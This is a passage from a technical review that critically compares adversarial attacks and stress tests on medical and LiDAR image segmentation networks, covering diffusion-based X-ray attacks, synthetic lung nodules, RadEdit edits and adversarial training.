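*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses a generator that turns a label map into a photograph. At several layers, the generator scales its feature maps by $\gamma$ and shifts them by $\beta$, both of which it computes from the label map. The attack keeps the label map fixed and changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to raise the segmentation network's error. The label map therefore serves as the reference labelling for every attacked image. But the label map controls the image through $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so a large change to them could make the image stop matching the map.

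They chose these variables because small changes to an ordinary latent code can alter the whole image. The same problem arose with *SCA* (2024), an attack that uses a diffusion model on photographs. Tightly limiting changes to the code therefore doesn't guarantee a small change to the image.

Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, attacked networks that label laser scans for self-driving cars. They know of only one earlier diffusion attack on segmentation, which targeted 3D point clouds. Each pixel of their 64×1024 images holds the distance to the nearest surface. Their generator is a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image (the latent) and then decodes the result to full size. A label map tells it what belongs where. The attack works like this:

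1. Start from random noise and run the first half of the 50 denoising steps normally, so that the layout of the scene settles.
2. After each later step, decode the latent, run the segmentation network on the result, and compute the cross-entropy against the label map.
3. Move the latent $z$ a distance $s$ along the gradient $g$ of that error, and continue denoising:

$$z \leftarrow z + s\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

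Bouras and colleagues also generated every scene from the same noise with the attack switched off. This is a valuable control, because it separates the effect of the attack from the effect of using synthetic scans at all. They took gradients from a network called CENet and also tested the scans on another, RangeNet++. For comparison, they ran SegPGD, a version of PGD designed for segmentation, on the unattacked synthetic scans. The last column measures how far a set of scans is from real ones, and lower is better:

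| Attack | Relative loss of mean IoU, CENet | Relative loss, RangeNet++ | Distance from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Diffusion, $s=3$ | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Diffusion, $s=6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, $s=10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

The diffusion attack at $s=6$ transfers much better than SegPGD at the tighter limit, as Bouras and colleagues stress, but SegPGD at 0.016 beats the diffusion attack at $s=10$ in all three columns. The case for the diffusion attack then depends on its images looking more natural than the distance score suggests. This is possible, since SegPGD leaves visible noise at a much looser limit of 0.120, but nobody tested it with viewers.

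The relative losses also start from a very low base. CENet's mean IoU on synthetic scans was only 9.19% even without an attack, because it had trained on real ones. Single-class results are easier to interpret. At $s=10$, CENet's IoU for cars fell from 42.1% to 1.2%, and RangeNet++'s fell from 68.5% to 16.6%. The networks clearly stopped finding the cars specified in the label map. It is less clear whether the altered scans still contained those cars, because the attack changed the scenes' geometry and nobody checked the labels afterwards.

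### Lung nodules that a detector doubts

A lung nodule is a small rounded spot on a CT scan that may be an early cancer. *No Surprises* (Liu, Setio and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-stage nodule detector. One set of networks proposes many candidate locations, and a classifier then examines a 64×64×64-voxel cube (about 4 cm wide) around each candidate and outputs its confidence that the cube contains a nodule. Liu and colleagues attacked only the classifier.

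Their generator is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, trained on nodules cut out of real scans. A Wasserstein discriminator pushed it to add the fine detail that autoencoders tend to blur. After training, they discarded the encoder and the discriminator. To place a nodule $g(z)$ in a healthy piece of lung $x$, they used a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the nodule and 0 elsewhere:

$$g(z)\oplus x = m\,g(z) + (1-m)\,x$$

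They then drew a random code $z$ and ran PGD on the code instead of on the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le 0.15}\; C\Big(f\big(g(z+\delta)\oplus x\big),\ \text{“nodule”}\Big)$$

Each search took 20 steps of size 0.05. The numbers in a random code have a standard deviation of 1, so 0.15 is a short distance. The nodules look similar before and after the search, but afterward they are generally smaller and more often have a hazy "ground-glass" part, which is relatively rare in the real data.

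On 10,000 nodules of each kind, the classifier's mean confidence was 0.82 for randomly generated nodules and 0.53 for searched ones. Real nodules scored 0.86, only slightly higher than the random ones. The classifier's training loss was designed to produce scores near 0.5 on unfamiliar inputs, so a mean of 0.53 indicates uncertainty rather than a confident miss. Pixel-wise PGD on real nodules lowered the mean confidence much further, to 0.25.

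Liu and colleagues treat a low score on a synthetic nodule as a sign of a hard case. *FreeTumor* (2025), a method that adds synthetic tumours to CT scans, assumes nearly the opposite, that a tumour is more likely to be realistic if a segmentation network finds it. It therefore trains its generator to make tumours that the network finds. By that standard, Liu and colleagues' search would favour unrealistic nodules. They concede that a person can tell some of their synthetic nodules from real ones, and they didn't have radiologists rate them. But the shift towards ground-glass nodules suggests that the search found at least some real weaknesses, since detectors are known to tend to miss this type.

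### Retraining on nodules and on noise

If the nodules found by the search resemble real hard cases, training on them should help with real scans. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier with different additions to its training data and tested each version on 174 difficult real scans from their own collection and 272 real scans from the American National Lung Screening Trial (NLST). The score is the average share of nodules detected at seven settings that allow from one eighth of a false alarm to eight false alarms per scan.

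| Added to the training data | Own scans | NLST scans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.90% | 83.60% |
| Random synthetic nodules | 90.76% | 85.81% |
| Searched nodules | 91.22% | 87.89% |
| Random Poisson noise | 91.98% | 86.33% |
| Adversarial noise | 90.07% | 85.63% |

Training on searched nodules raised the NLST score by 4.3 points, but training on random nodules gave about half that gain. On Liu and colleagues' own scans, searched nodules raised the score only half a point more than random ones, and Poisson noise worked better than either. The reported intervals on NLST are wide, from 74.2% to 91.9% for the original classifier and from 81.2% to 93.9% after training on searched nodules. Both classifiers were tested on the same scans, so a paired comparison could be more precise than these overlapping intervals suggest, but the paper doesn't give one.

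Most of the NLST gain comes from the strictest settings. At one eighth of a false alarm per scan, the share of nodules found rose from 53.7% to 74.4%. At one false alarm per scan, it fell from 91.4% to 90.6%. The strictest setting allows 34 false alarms across all 272 scans, so a few confusing spots could change the result a lot. There is reasonable evidence that synthetic nodules help, but only weak evidence that the search does.

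The same experiments show how little training on nodules does against pixel noise. These are mean confidences, which should be high in every column except the last, where the input is pure noise that PGD has adjusted to look like a nodule to the original classifier:

| Classifier | Searched nodules | Real nodules | Real nodules with adversarial noise | Adversarial noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
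| Original | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Trained on searched nodules | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Trained on adversarial noise | not reported | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

After training on searched nodules, the classifier recognised almost all of them but was still easy to fool with noise. The two weaknesses therefore seem largely separate, though Liu and colleagues don't report whether training on noise helps with searched nodules.

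The 0.91 under adversarial noise may also overstate the retrained classifier's robustness. Liu and colleagues made their training noise by attacking the original classifier, and they say they made some of the test noise the same way. If the nodule test used such noise, the retrained classifier resisted noise designed for the original, and a new attack on the retrained classifier might have lowered the score much further.

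### Steering a diffusion model through its text input

Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, takes a written description along with the noisy latent. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used this text input to attack classifiers. Their prompt describes a chest X-ray and contains a made-up word with no fixed meaning. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers $e$. The attack compresses the real X-ray to a latent $z_0$, adds noise $\epsilon$, and has the diffusion model estimate the noise as $\hat\epsilon$, given $e$. It then subtracts the estimate in a single step:

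$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon \qquad\qquad \hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,e)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Decoding $\hat z_0$ gives the attacked X-ray. The attack then backpropagates the classifier's loss through the frozen decoder and diffusion model to update the text encoder. For the binary task, the loss is the cross-entropy against the opposite of the true label. When the classifier detects many diseases, the attack aims to hide every disease present, and an additional loss term keeps the image similar to the original in the features of VGG19, a network trained on photographs.

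Substituting the first equation into the second shows what the text can change:

$$\hat z_0 - z_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)$$

A perfect noise estimate would recover the original latent exactly. The attack makes the estimate slightly wrong, and the noise level determines how much that error changes the latent. The error is multiplied by 0.23 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.95$ and by 1 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$. At low noise, then, the X-ray keeps its anatomy mainly because the model barely changes it. Pal and colleagues argue that their images stay realistic because the diffusion model has learned what X-rays look like, but that argument only covers text inputs similar to those in its training, and nothing keeps the adjusted text encoder's output within that range. *SCA* avoids changing the text input, on the grounds that it carries much of the image's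 meaning.

*Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same design earlier, on breast ultrasound. Its Stable Diffusion model had no extra training on medical images, so it is unlikely to have learned what a realistic ultrasound scan looks like. Using only the 50 lowest noise levels probably did more to preserve the images than the model did. On a dataset of 780 scans, the attack fooled three classifiers 96% to 98% of the time and took about three minutes per image. Removing the loss term meant to preserve the image hardly changed any of the scores, although Medghalchi and colleagues saw more streaks without it. No clinician assessed the results.

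### Chest X-ray results and weak baselines

Pal and colleagues measured damage with the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1. The Carlini-Wagner attack in the table searches for a very small pixel change that causes an error. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung.

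| Task and classifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| 15 diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| 15 diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
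| 15 diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every row, but the pixel-wise attacks look far too weak. PGD with access to a classifier's gradients can usually flip nearly every prediction, which would rank diseased images below healthy ones and push the AUROC towards 0. Here PGD lowered the atelectasis ResNet's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, a smaller drop than single-step FGSM caused.

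One possible explanation is that Pal and colleagues made the atelectasis attacks on DenseNet and reused the images on the other two classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* reports that PGD images made on a U-Net cut that U-Net's Dice score from 85.5% to 21.4% but lowered another network, SegResNet, only from 89.7% to 88.1%. FGSM transferred slightly better, lowering SegResNet to 86.7%. The atelectasis rows follow the same pattern, with PGD stronger than FGSM on DenseNet and weaker on the others. But Pal and colleagues list transfer between classifiers as future work, so badly chosen settings may be the better explanation. They don't state the limits on pixel changes.

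The study by Medghalchi and colleagues has a similar problem. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and fooled one ultrasound classifier 55% of the time, while their FGSM attack fooled it 96% of the time in one step. FGSM had a looser perturbation limit (0.05 against 0.03), but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Neither study is good evidence that searching through a diffusion model does more damage than a well-run pixel-wise attack.

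The image-similarity scores of Pal and colleagues also favour their method. SSIM should be high. LPIPS, which compares two images in the features of a trained network, should be low, and so should FID, which compares whole collections of images:

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.516 | 0.805 | 145.6 |
| PGD | 0.812 | 0.608 | 86.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.849 | 0.240 | 62.6 |
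| Diffusion | 0.908 | 0.167 | 51.2 |

An SSIM of 0.516 means that FGSM visibly damaged the X-rays, so at these settings the pixel-wise attacks were both easy to see and rather ineffective. The LPIPS comparison also favors the diffusion attack on the multi-disease classifiers, because that attack trains on a very similar measure.

Simple defences barely helped. On the multi-disease EfficientNet, blurring the attacked X-rays raised the AUROC under the diffusion attack from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Adversarial training with 75% attacked images raised it to 0.536, still close to guessing. The same training brought the AUROC under PGD to 0.599. Pal and colleagues don't report how the retrained classifier did on clean X-rays.

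### Did the X-rays still show the same disease?

Label validity matters for classifiers too, since an attack might actually remove the signs of disease. Pal and colleagues had a clinician assess the altered X-rays. The clinical interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the multi-disease task. The 73.8% figure appears only in the abstract. For the other 26.2% of the multi-disease images, the original label may no longer be correct.

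How much of the damage could such changes explain? Suppose that a share $p$ of both diseased and healthy images swap appearance completely, and the classifier is exactly as good as before. If its AUROC was $A$, its score against the old labels becomes

$$A(1-2p) + p$$

For the multi-disease EfficientNet, with $A=0.799$ and $p=0.262$, this gives 0.64. The measured value under attack was 0.44. Even on this generous assumption, changed cases explain less than half of the fall, so the attack did fool the classifiers, but by less than the table implies.

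The 26.2% figure is uncertain because clinicians don't always give the same answer when they read the same X-ray twice, and Pal and colleagues report no repeat readings of unaltered images. They also don't say how many images the clinician saw, and they describe the assessment as initial and needing more radiologists. *SCOOTER* (2025) had paid participants judge diffusion attacks on photographs, but judging whether an X-ray still shows the same disease requires medical training.

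### New X-rays from edited reports

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, also used Stable Diffusion on chest X-rays but didn't search for a failure. They edited the findings in a radiologist's report and generated a new X-ray from the edited text. Some edits replaced one sign of a disease with another sign of the same disease, and others added a second disease. Seven classifiers misclassified 47.3% of the X-rays from the first kind of edit and 88.2% from the second. For the second kind, a correct answer had to rank both diseases at the top.

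These error rates are weak evidence about the effect of the edits, because Rafferty and colleagues didn't generate X-rays from unedited reports to measure how many errors the classifiers make on synthetic images anyway. On the generated images, all seven classifiers had a mean AUROC between 0.52 and 0.55, close to guessing. The classifiers may work poorly on synthetic X-rays, or the X-rays may not show what the reports describe. Adding a second disease also changes the correct answer by design, so an error there is a failure on a different and harder case.

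### What would carry over to organ outlines

The search would be easy to adapt to segmentation. Liu and colleagues say their method also applies to segmentation as long as gradients can pass through both the generator and the target network, and Bouras and colleagues only had to use cross-entropy over all pixels. It is harder to know the correct outline after the attack.

Pasting a lesion into a scan is the most promising approach. The mask $m$ that Liu and colleagues use to insert a nodule could also serve as the reference outline, and the surrounding anatomy doesn't change. This would work well for solid nodules with sharp edges. Ground-glass nodules, which the search tends to produce, have edges that fade, so their outline would depend on the threshold set for $m$.

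False alarms may be easier to test. *Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images in which a detector reports a bowel polyp that isn't there. The model learns to generate only the background tissue around polyps, so the correct answer should be "no polyp". Any lesion that a segmentation network outlined in such an image would be an error, unless the diffusion model had generated something resembling a polyp.

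Regenerating the whole scan, as Pal and colleagues do, is much riskier. Their clinician judged whether the diagnosis had changed, which is a loose test for segmentation. An X-ray can still show the same collapsed lung after the lung's border has moved by several pixels, and even a perfect network would then get a lower Dice score against the original outline. *Unsupervised Histopathology Image Synthesis* (2017), which trains a generator to make microscope images that are hard to segment, warns that the true outlines would change significantly if the term rewarding difficulty were too strong. A study of organ outlines would need experts to redraw them on the attacked scans.

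Compression could also move a border without any attack, because a latent diffusion model encodes and decodes every scan, and small structures may lose detail. Running the same scans through the model with the attack switched off would measure this loss. Stable Diffusion also makes two-dimensional images, so nothing would keep one attacked CT slice consistent with the next. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating nodules in three dimensions, which is much easier for a 4 cm cube than for a whole abdomen.

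## Stress tests that edit images without searching for the worst case

An attack keeps whichever change does the most damage. A stress test fixes the change in advance, applies it to every scan in a test set and reports the average result. Let $T$ be the chosen change, such as adding a pacemaker to a chest X-ray, and $y_T$ the correct outline for the changed image. The test measures the fall

$$\Delta_T = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{Dice}\big(f(x),\,y\big) - \text{Dice}\big(f(T(x)),\,y_T\big)\Big]$$

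The choice of $T$ doesn't depend on the network $f$, so the same images can test any number of networks. But a stress test only finds failures that somebody thought to look for. It also needs a realistic change for which $y_T$ is still known, which is trivial for a mirror image but difficult for most diseases.

### A left-right flip

*Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (Rassekh, 2026) flipped 180 abdominal CT scans from left to right and ran them through TotalSegmentator, a widely used tool that labels 117 structures. It then flipped the output back and compared it with the output for the original scan. The mean Dice score between the two was 0.00 for the spleen, 0.36 to 0.40 for the liver and 0.97 for the spinal cord. In one example, the spleen label covered the liver. A second tool, CADS, failed in much the same way on 120 of these scans, and the two tools' liver scores correlated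 strongly across scans (0.83).

The likely cause is that the developers trained both tools without mirrored images. A mirrored left kidney looks like a right one, so mirroring would have confused the labels. The networks therefore seem to have learned where organs usually lie, although Rassekh notes that proving this would take a controlled training experiment. About one person in 10,000 has mirrored organs, and the flipped scans are a simple model of such patients.

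Because the test uses no expert outlines, it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A Dice score of zero means at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but it doesn't show which. For the spleen, the wrong output is almost certainly the one from the altered scan, because even the plain U-Net in the abdominal CT experiment outlined the spleen accurately on unaltered scans.

### How RadEdit adds disease to a healthy lung

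Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, used a generator to make harder edits. They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections, paired with either the summary of the radiologist's report or a list of findings. To edit a new X-ray, the method works like this:

1. Add noise to the X-ray in steps. Store each noisy version, along with the random part of each denoising step that would lead the model back to the original.
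2. Start from the noisiest version and remove the noise again, reusing the stored random parts but with a new prompt, such as "New left upper lobe consolidation".
3. At every step, estimate the noise with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and without it ($\epsilon_u$), and combine the two using an edit mask $m_{\text{edit}}$, which is 1 where the disease should appear and 0 elsewhere:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_u + 15\,m_{\text{edit}}\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

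4. Overwrite everything inside a second mask, the keep mask, with the stored version from step 1.

The factor of 15 exaggerates the prompt's effect inside the edit mask, and the prompt has no direct effect outside it. The keep mask protects structures that the model tends to change along with the disease. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the two often appear together in the training images. A model prompted to remove the collapse may therefore remove the drain too. Areas in neither mask can still change a little, which lets the edit blend into its surroundings.

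For the segmentation test, Pérez-García and colleagues used the expert's lung outline as the edit mask. When they edited one lung, the keep mask covered the other, and when they edited both, the keep mask was empty. Neither mask therefore holds the border of an edited lung in place. The border stays put only because the stored noise preserves the patient's layout and the prompt acts only inside the lungs. The model also works on a compressed 64×64 version of a 512×512 X-ray, so each mask cell covers 8×8 pixels.

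### Results for two lung segmenters

Pérez-García and colleagues tested two networks with the same architecture. They trained one on 911 X-rays of mostly healthy patients from a dataset called MIMIC-Seg, and the other on 169,206 X-rays from CheXmask, which includes many abnormalities. They added three things to healthy X-rays: oedema (fluid that makes the lungs look hazy), a pacemaker, or consolidation (a white region where fluid or tissue has replaced the air). These are the Dice scores in percent, with a measure of the distance between the two outlines in brackets:

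| Test images | Trained on mostly healthy patients | Fall in Dice | Trained on varied patients | Fall in Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 97.4 (6.1) | – | 95.5 (11.6) | – |
| Oedema added | 93.8 (21.8) | 3.6 | 93.9 (22.8) | 1.6 |
| Pacemaker added | 85.0 (49.8) | 12.4 | 87.3 (29.5) | 8.2 |
| Consolidation added | 85.9 (44.1) | 11.5 | 88.1 (29.4) | 7.4 |

The network trained on mostly healthy patients drew the lung outline around the pacemaker, as if the lung ended there, and often left out the consolidated region. Both errors make sense for a network whose training images rarely showed a white patch inside a lung.

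The oedema row is harder to interpret because the two networks start from different scores but end with almost the same one. If CheXmask's outlines follow a slightly different convention, that could lower the second network's score by about two points on every test set, and the drops in score would be the right comparison. Otherwise, the two networks handle oedema equally well.

The edited sets contain 787, 744 and 1,577 X-rays, while the real test set has 115. Pérez-García and colleagues don't explain where the extra images came from. If they made several versions of each test image, the results come from far fewer patients than images. If they edited training images, the first network had already learned the outlines of those lungs, and its scores would probably fall further on X-rays it hadn't seen.

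### The better-trained network as a control

A drop in performance on edited images could mean that the network can't handle the disease, or that the editing left artefacts or moved the lung. To tell these apart, Pérez-García and colleagues compare the network with one trained on varied patients. Both networks process the same edited images, so artefacts should harm both.

This reasoning works well for the COVID-19 classifiers. One had learned to recognise which collection an X-ray came from, and its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5% when RadEdit removed the signs of COVID-19 but left the collection's typical markings in place. A classifier trained on positive and negative cases from the same source scored 74.4% on the real test images and 76.0% on the edited ones, so editing artefacts probably don't explain the first classifier's drop in accuracy.

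The lung results are harder to interpret because the control network's score fell too. For pacemakers and consolidation, it fell about two thirds as much as the other network's. Training on mostly healthy patients can explain only the remaining four points or so. The drop that both networks share could come from artefacts or a displaced border, or from real difficulty, since consolidation can completely hide the edge of a lung. Pérez-García and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the original outlines and the edited images.

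Even those four points are uncertain. A network trained on 169,206 images probably tolerates odd textures better than one trained on 911, so editing artefacts would also lower its score less. Running the same X-rays through RadEdit with a prompt for a healthy chest would show how much of the drop comes from editing alone. Real X-rays with pacemakers would be a better test, and CheXmask's 36,407 test images may well include enough of them.

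### When the editor moves the lung border

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits photographs without masks. A language model changes one detail in a photograph's caption, and a diffusion model redraws the photograph to match. The paper uses these edits to test classifiers, for which the label "dog sled" stays correct whatever breed of dog pulls the sled. One filter rejects captions that change the labelled object, and another rejects images that don't follow the new caption. Neither checks whether the object's edge has moved, which wouldn't affect a classifier's label.

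Pérez-García and colleagues gave LANCE and RadEdit the same oedema prompt and scored the network trained on varied patients against the original lung outlines, which remain correct only if the edit leaves the lung borders in place. They also varied the inversion, the method for recovering noise from the real X-ray. They compared DDPM inversion, described above, with DDIM inversion, an older method that runs the diffusion model backwards.

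| Editor and inversion | Dice | Distance between outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited X-rays | 95.5 | 11.6 |
| LANCE, DDIM | 78.9 | 65.1 |
| LANCE, DDPM | 80.1 | 69.5 |
| RadEdit, DDIM | 86.2 | 39.8 |
| RadEdit, DDPM | 93.9 | 22.8 |

The network and the requested disease are the same in every edited row, so the 15-point gap between the first LANCE result and the last RadEdit result comes from the editing. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the gap to LANCE changing the position and shape of the lung border. A team that had used only LANCE would have reported that oedema lowers this network's score by 16.6 points, but the drop is only 1.6 points with RadEdit, the better editor. The effect of moved organs on the Dice score was measured here, whereas it could only be estimated by calculation for the abdominal CT attack.

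The comparison is still indirect, because LANCE may also have drawn heavier oedema or damaged the texture of the lungs, which would lower the score without moving any border. Nobody redrew the outlines on the edited X-rays. The comparison also covers only oedema, while the largest falls in score came from pacemakers and consolidation.

RadEdit's quality filter doesn't close this gap. It uses a network trained on X-rays and reports to score how well the change in the image matches the change in the text, and discards edits that match poorly. Pérez-García and colleagues say that this score is unsuited to detecting the artefacts that LANCE introduces. Human readers can check more than the filter does. For *RoentMod* (2025), another chest X-ray editor, two radiologists read 800 edited X-rays between them and recorded which diseases each one showed, but they didn't check the lung borders.

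Methods for editing ordinary photographs have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) call it "edits leakage", where changing one object's colour also alters details around it. They restrict the edit with a mask, then use another segmentation network to exclude regions where the image no longer seems to match its labels. This could also exclude regions that are hard for every network to segment, which would make the tested networks look more robust than they are.

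### Hearts that RadEdit cannot enlarge

Pérez-García and colleagues couldn't test the effect of an enlarged heart, although it is a common finding. A larger heart covers more of the lung, so the original lung outline would be wrong. They suggest enlarging the heart outline first and trimming the lung outline to fit.

Yin and colleagues do something similar with photographs. Their program moves or rescales an object, and a diffusion model fills in the background. Because the program sets the object's new position and size, it can compute where the label belongs. This is harder with a heart, which doesn't enlarge evenly and shifts the organs around it.

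Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, trained a generator to redraw a chest X-ray with a heart of a chosen area. The redrawn hearts missed the requested area by 8.5% on average, but a segmentation network measured their area, and another guided the training. If such a network also supplied the new reference outline, the stress test would only measure whether the tested network agrees with that network.

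Pérez-García and colleagues also note that someone must still guess how a network might fail before building the test, and that a drop in the score may reflect a poor edit rather than a weakness that would matter in a hospital.

### Do edited images predict real performance?

The results of a stress test on edited images can be checked against real images of the same kind, when these exist. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this for classifiers in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one scanner, then tested them on real images from another scanner and on images that a generator had redrawn as if that scanner had taken them. Across 18 pairs of results, the change in performance on redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real ones. For sharpening, the best simple edit,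 the correlation was 0.30.

The 0.93 correlation slightly overstates how well the method predicts performance. The 18 pairs form two groups, since performance dropped on one scanner and improved on the other, and a test that gets both directions right will show a high correlation even if it ranks the classifiers within each group poorly. The rank correlation over the same pairs was only 0.49. On mammograms the ordinary correlation was 0.69, and the redrawn images underestimated how much performance dropped. The generator was also trained on images from the target scanners, so the method can't predict performance on a scanner without available images.

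Even so, the lung results have much weaker support, because Pérez-García and colleagues never compared the drop in Dice on edited X-rays with the drop on real X-rays from patients with the same conditions.

### Ordinary image degradations

Blur, noise and glare are simpler to add than disease, and most of them leave the anatomy where it was. *MedFM-Robust* applied 19 such degradations to MedSAM and SAM-Med2D on skin photographs, bowel endoscopy, brain MRI and images of the optic disc and cup. It compares several ways of adapting the two models to each dataset and reports the fall in IoU:

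| How the model was adapted | Mean fall in IoU |
|---|---|
| Retraining all weights | 0.025 |
| Retraining only the encoder | 0.029 |
| Retraining only the decoder | 0.029 |
| LoRA | 0.048 |

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, which saves memory. Models adapted this way lost 0.028 at low severity and 0.065 at high severity. *MedFM-Robust* concludes that the method of adaptation matters most for robustness. But the LoRA versions were less accurate even on clean images, where SAM-Med2D reached an IoU of 0.628 on bowel polyps, compared with 0.826 after full retraining. They may have learned the task less well, and longer training or a larger correction might have closed part of the gap.

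The losses in Dice score are small. A fall in IoU from 0.900 to 0.875 lowers Dice from 0.947 to 0.933. The models' box or point prompts probably help when the image is poor. Some losses are larger than the averages. On the optic disc, degradations specific to eye imaging lowered the score of the LoRA version of SAM-Med2D by 0.109.

The evidence is weaker than the benchmark's summary suggests that degradations specific to one imaging method do the most harm. These degradations make up 9 of the 15 most damaging types (60%), but they also make up 28 of the 40 types in the full benchmark (70%). For the fully retrained models, averaging the per-dataset results gives a fall of about 0.023 for these degradations and 0.021 for general ones.

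It is also hard to relate the severity of these edits to clinical scans. *MedFM-Robust* sets its five levels by SSIM, from above 0.90 at the mildest to between 0.50 and 0.59 at the harshest, but hospitals don't record the SSIM of their scans. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, chose their levels by eye and say that these aren't calibrated clinical grades. Their strongest shading field turns the corners of the image black. Radiation dose is a more useful scale because hospitals set it. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) simulated low-dose chest CT and compared the outlines with those from full-dose scans. Agreement fell with every reduction in dose, but it stayed high for the liver and lungs and dropped more for a single vertebra.

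### What a hospital can do with the results

If an attack succeeds on 90% of a hospital's chest X-rays, the hospital learns that someone with the right access could make its lung segmenter fail, but not which future X-rays need extra care. The pacemaker test identifies a group of patients the hospital can find in its records, so staff can outline their lungs by hand.

Knowing which patients are affected also makes it possible to see how much an overall average can hide. If 3% of patients have pacemakers and their Dice scores are 12.4 points lower, the average over all patients falls by only 0.4 points. Routine monitoring would probably miss such a small drop, even though the outlines for those patients are poor.

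Degradation benchmarks help with other decisions, such as how to adapt a model to local images or when to repeat a blurred scan instead of segmenting it. A hospital could use the dose results to estimate how far it can lower the radiation before the segmentation of small structures becomes unreliable. For mirrored anatomy, Rassekh suggests automatically checking where the liver and spleen are before anyone uses the outlines.

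## Retraining experiments: do generated attacks make networks more robust?

Chen and colleagues end their paper on the abdominal CT attack by proposing to use the generated slices as extra training images, so that the segmentation network learns to resist attacks, but they report no retraining results. Other groups have since trained segmentation networks on scans with warping, shading or noise chosen to cause errors. Most aimed to improve segmentation of ordinary scans, and few measured resistance to attack.

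### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training lowers a network's error on a fixed set of scans. Adversarial training first alters each scan to raise the error, then trains the network on the altered scan. Let $T_t$ be a change with settings $t$, $S$ the set of allowed settings and $y_t$ the correct labels for the changed scan. The problem is then

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{t\in S}\;C\big(f_\theta(T_t(x)),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

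where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which no longer stay fixed. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training. For pixel-wise noise, $t$ is the noise pattern and the labels don't change. For a deformation, $t$ describes the displacements, and $y_t$ is the deformed outline.

Finding the true maximum for every scan would take far too long, so programs approximate it with a few gradient steps. Each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so a training update with ten PGD steps takes about eleven times as much computation. The choice of $S$ also matters, because training only against shading doesn't expose the network to noise.

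Retraining can change a network's accuracy on clean scans similar to its training data, scans from other patient groups or hospitals, and attacked scans. A gain on one kind of scan is weak evidence of a gain on the others. *Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training*, which isn't specific to medicine, studies data augmentation, or altering training images to add variety. It reports that harder alterations can make a network more resistant to attack but somewhat less accurate, while more diverse ones can improve both.

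Measuring resistance also requires a new attack on the retrained network, for the same reason that the ultrasound defences needed one.

### Shading with sixteen numbers

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, trained a U-Net on heart scans with harmful shading. (Liang Chen and Rueckert, who worked on the CT attack, are among the co-authors.) They used no generator. In MRI, a bias field multiplies the brightness of each pixel, so the altered scan is

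$$x' = x\cdot\Phi(c)$$

where $c$ holds 16 control points on a 4×4 grid. Smooth interpolation turns these into a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 for every pixel. A pixel-wise search on the same 128×128 scans would adjust 16,384 numbers. The interpolation also guarantees a smooth field, which the size penalties in the CT attack did not. As with the shadows in the CT attack, the expert outlines remain valid.

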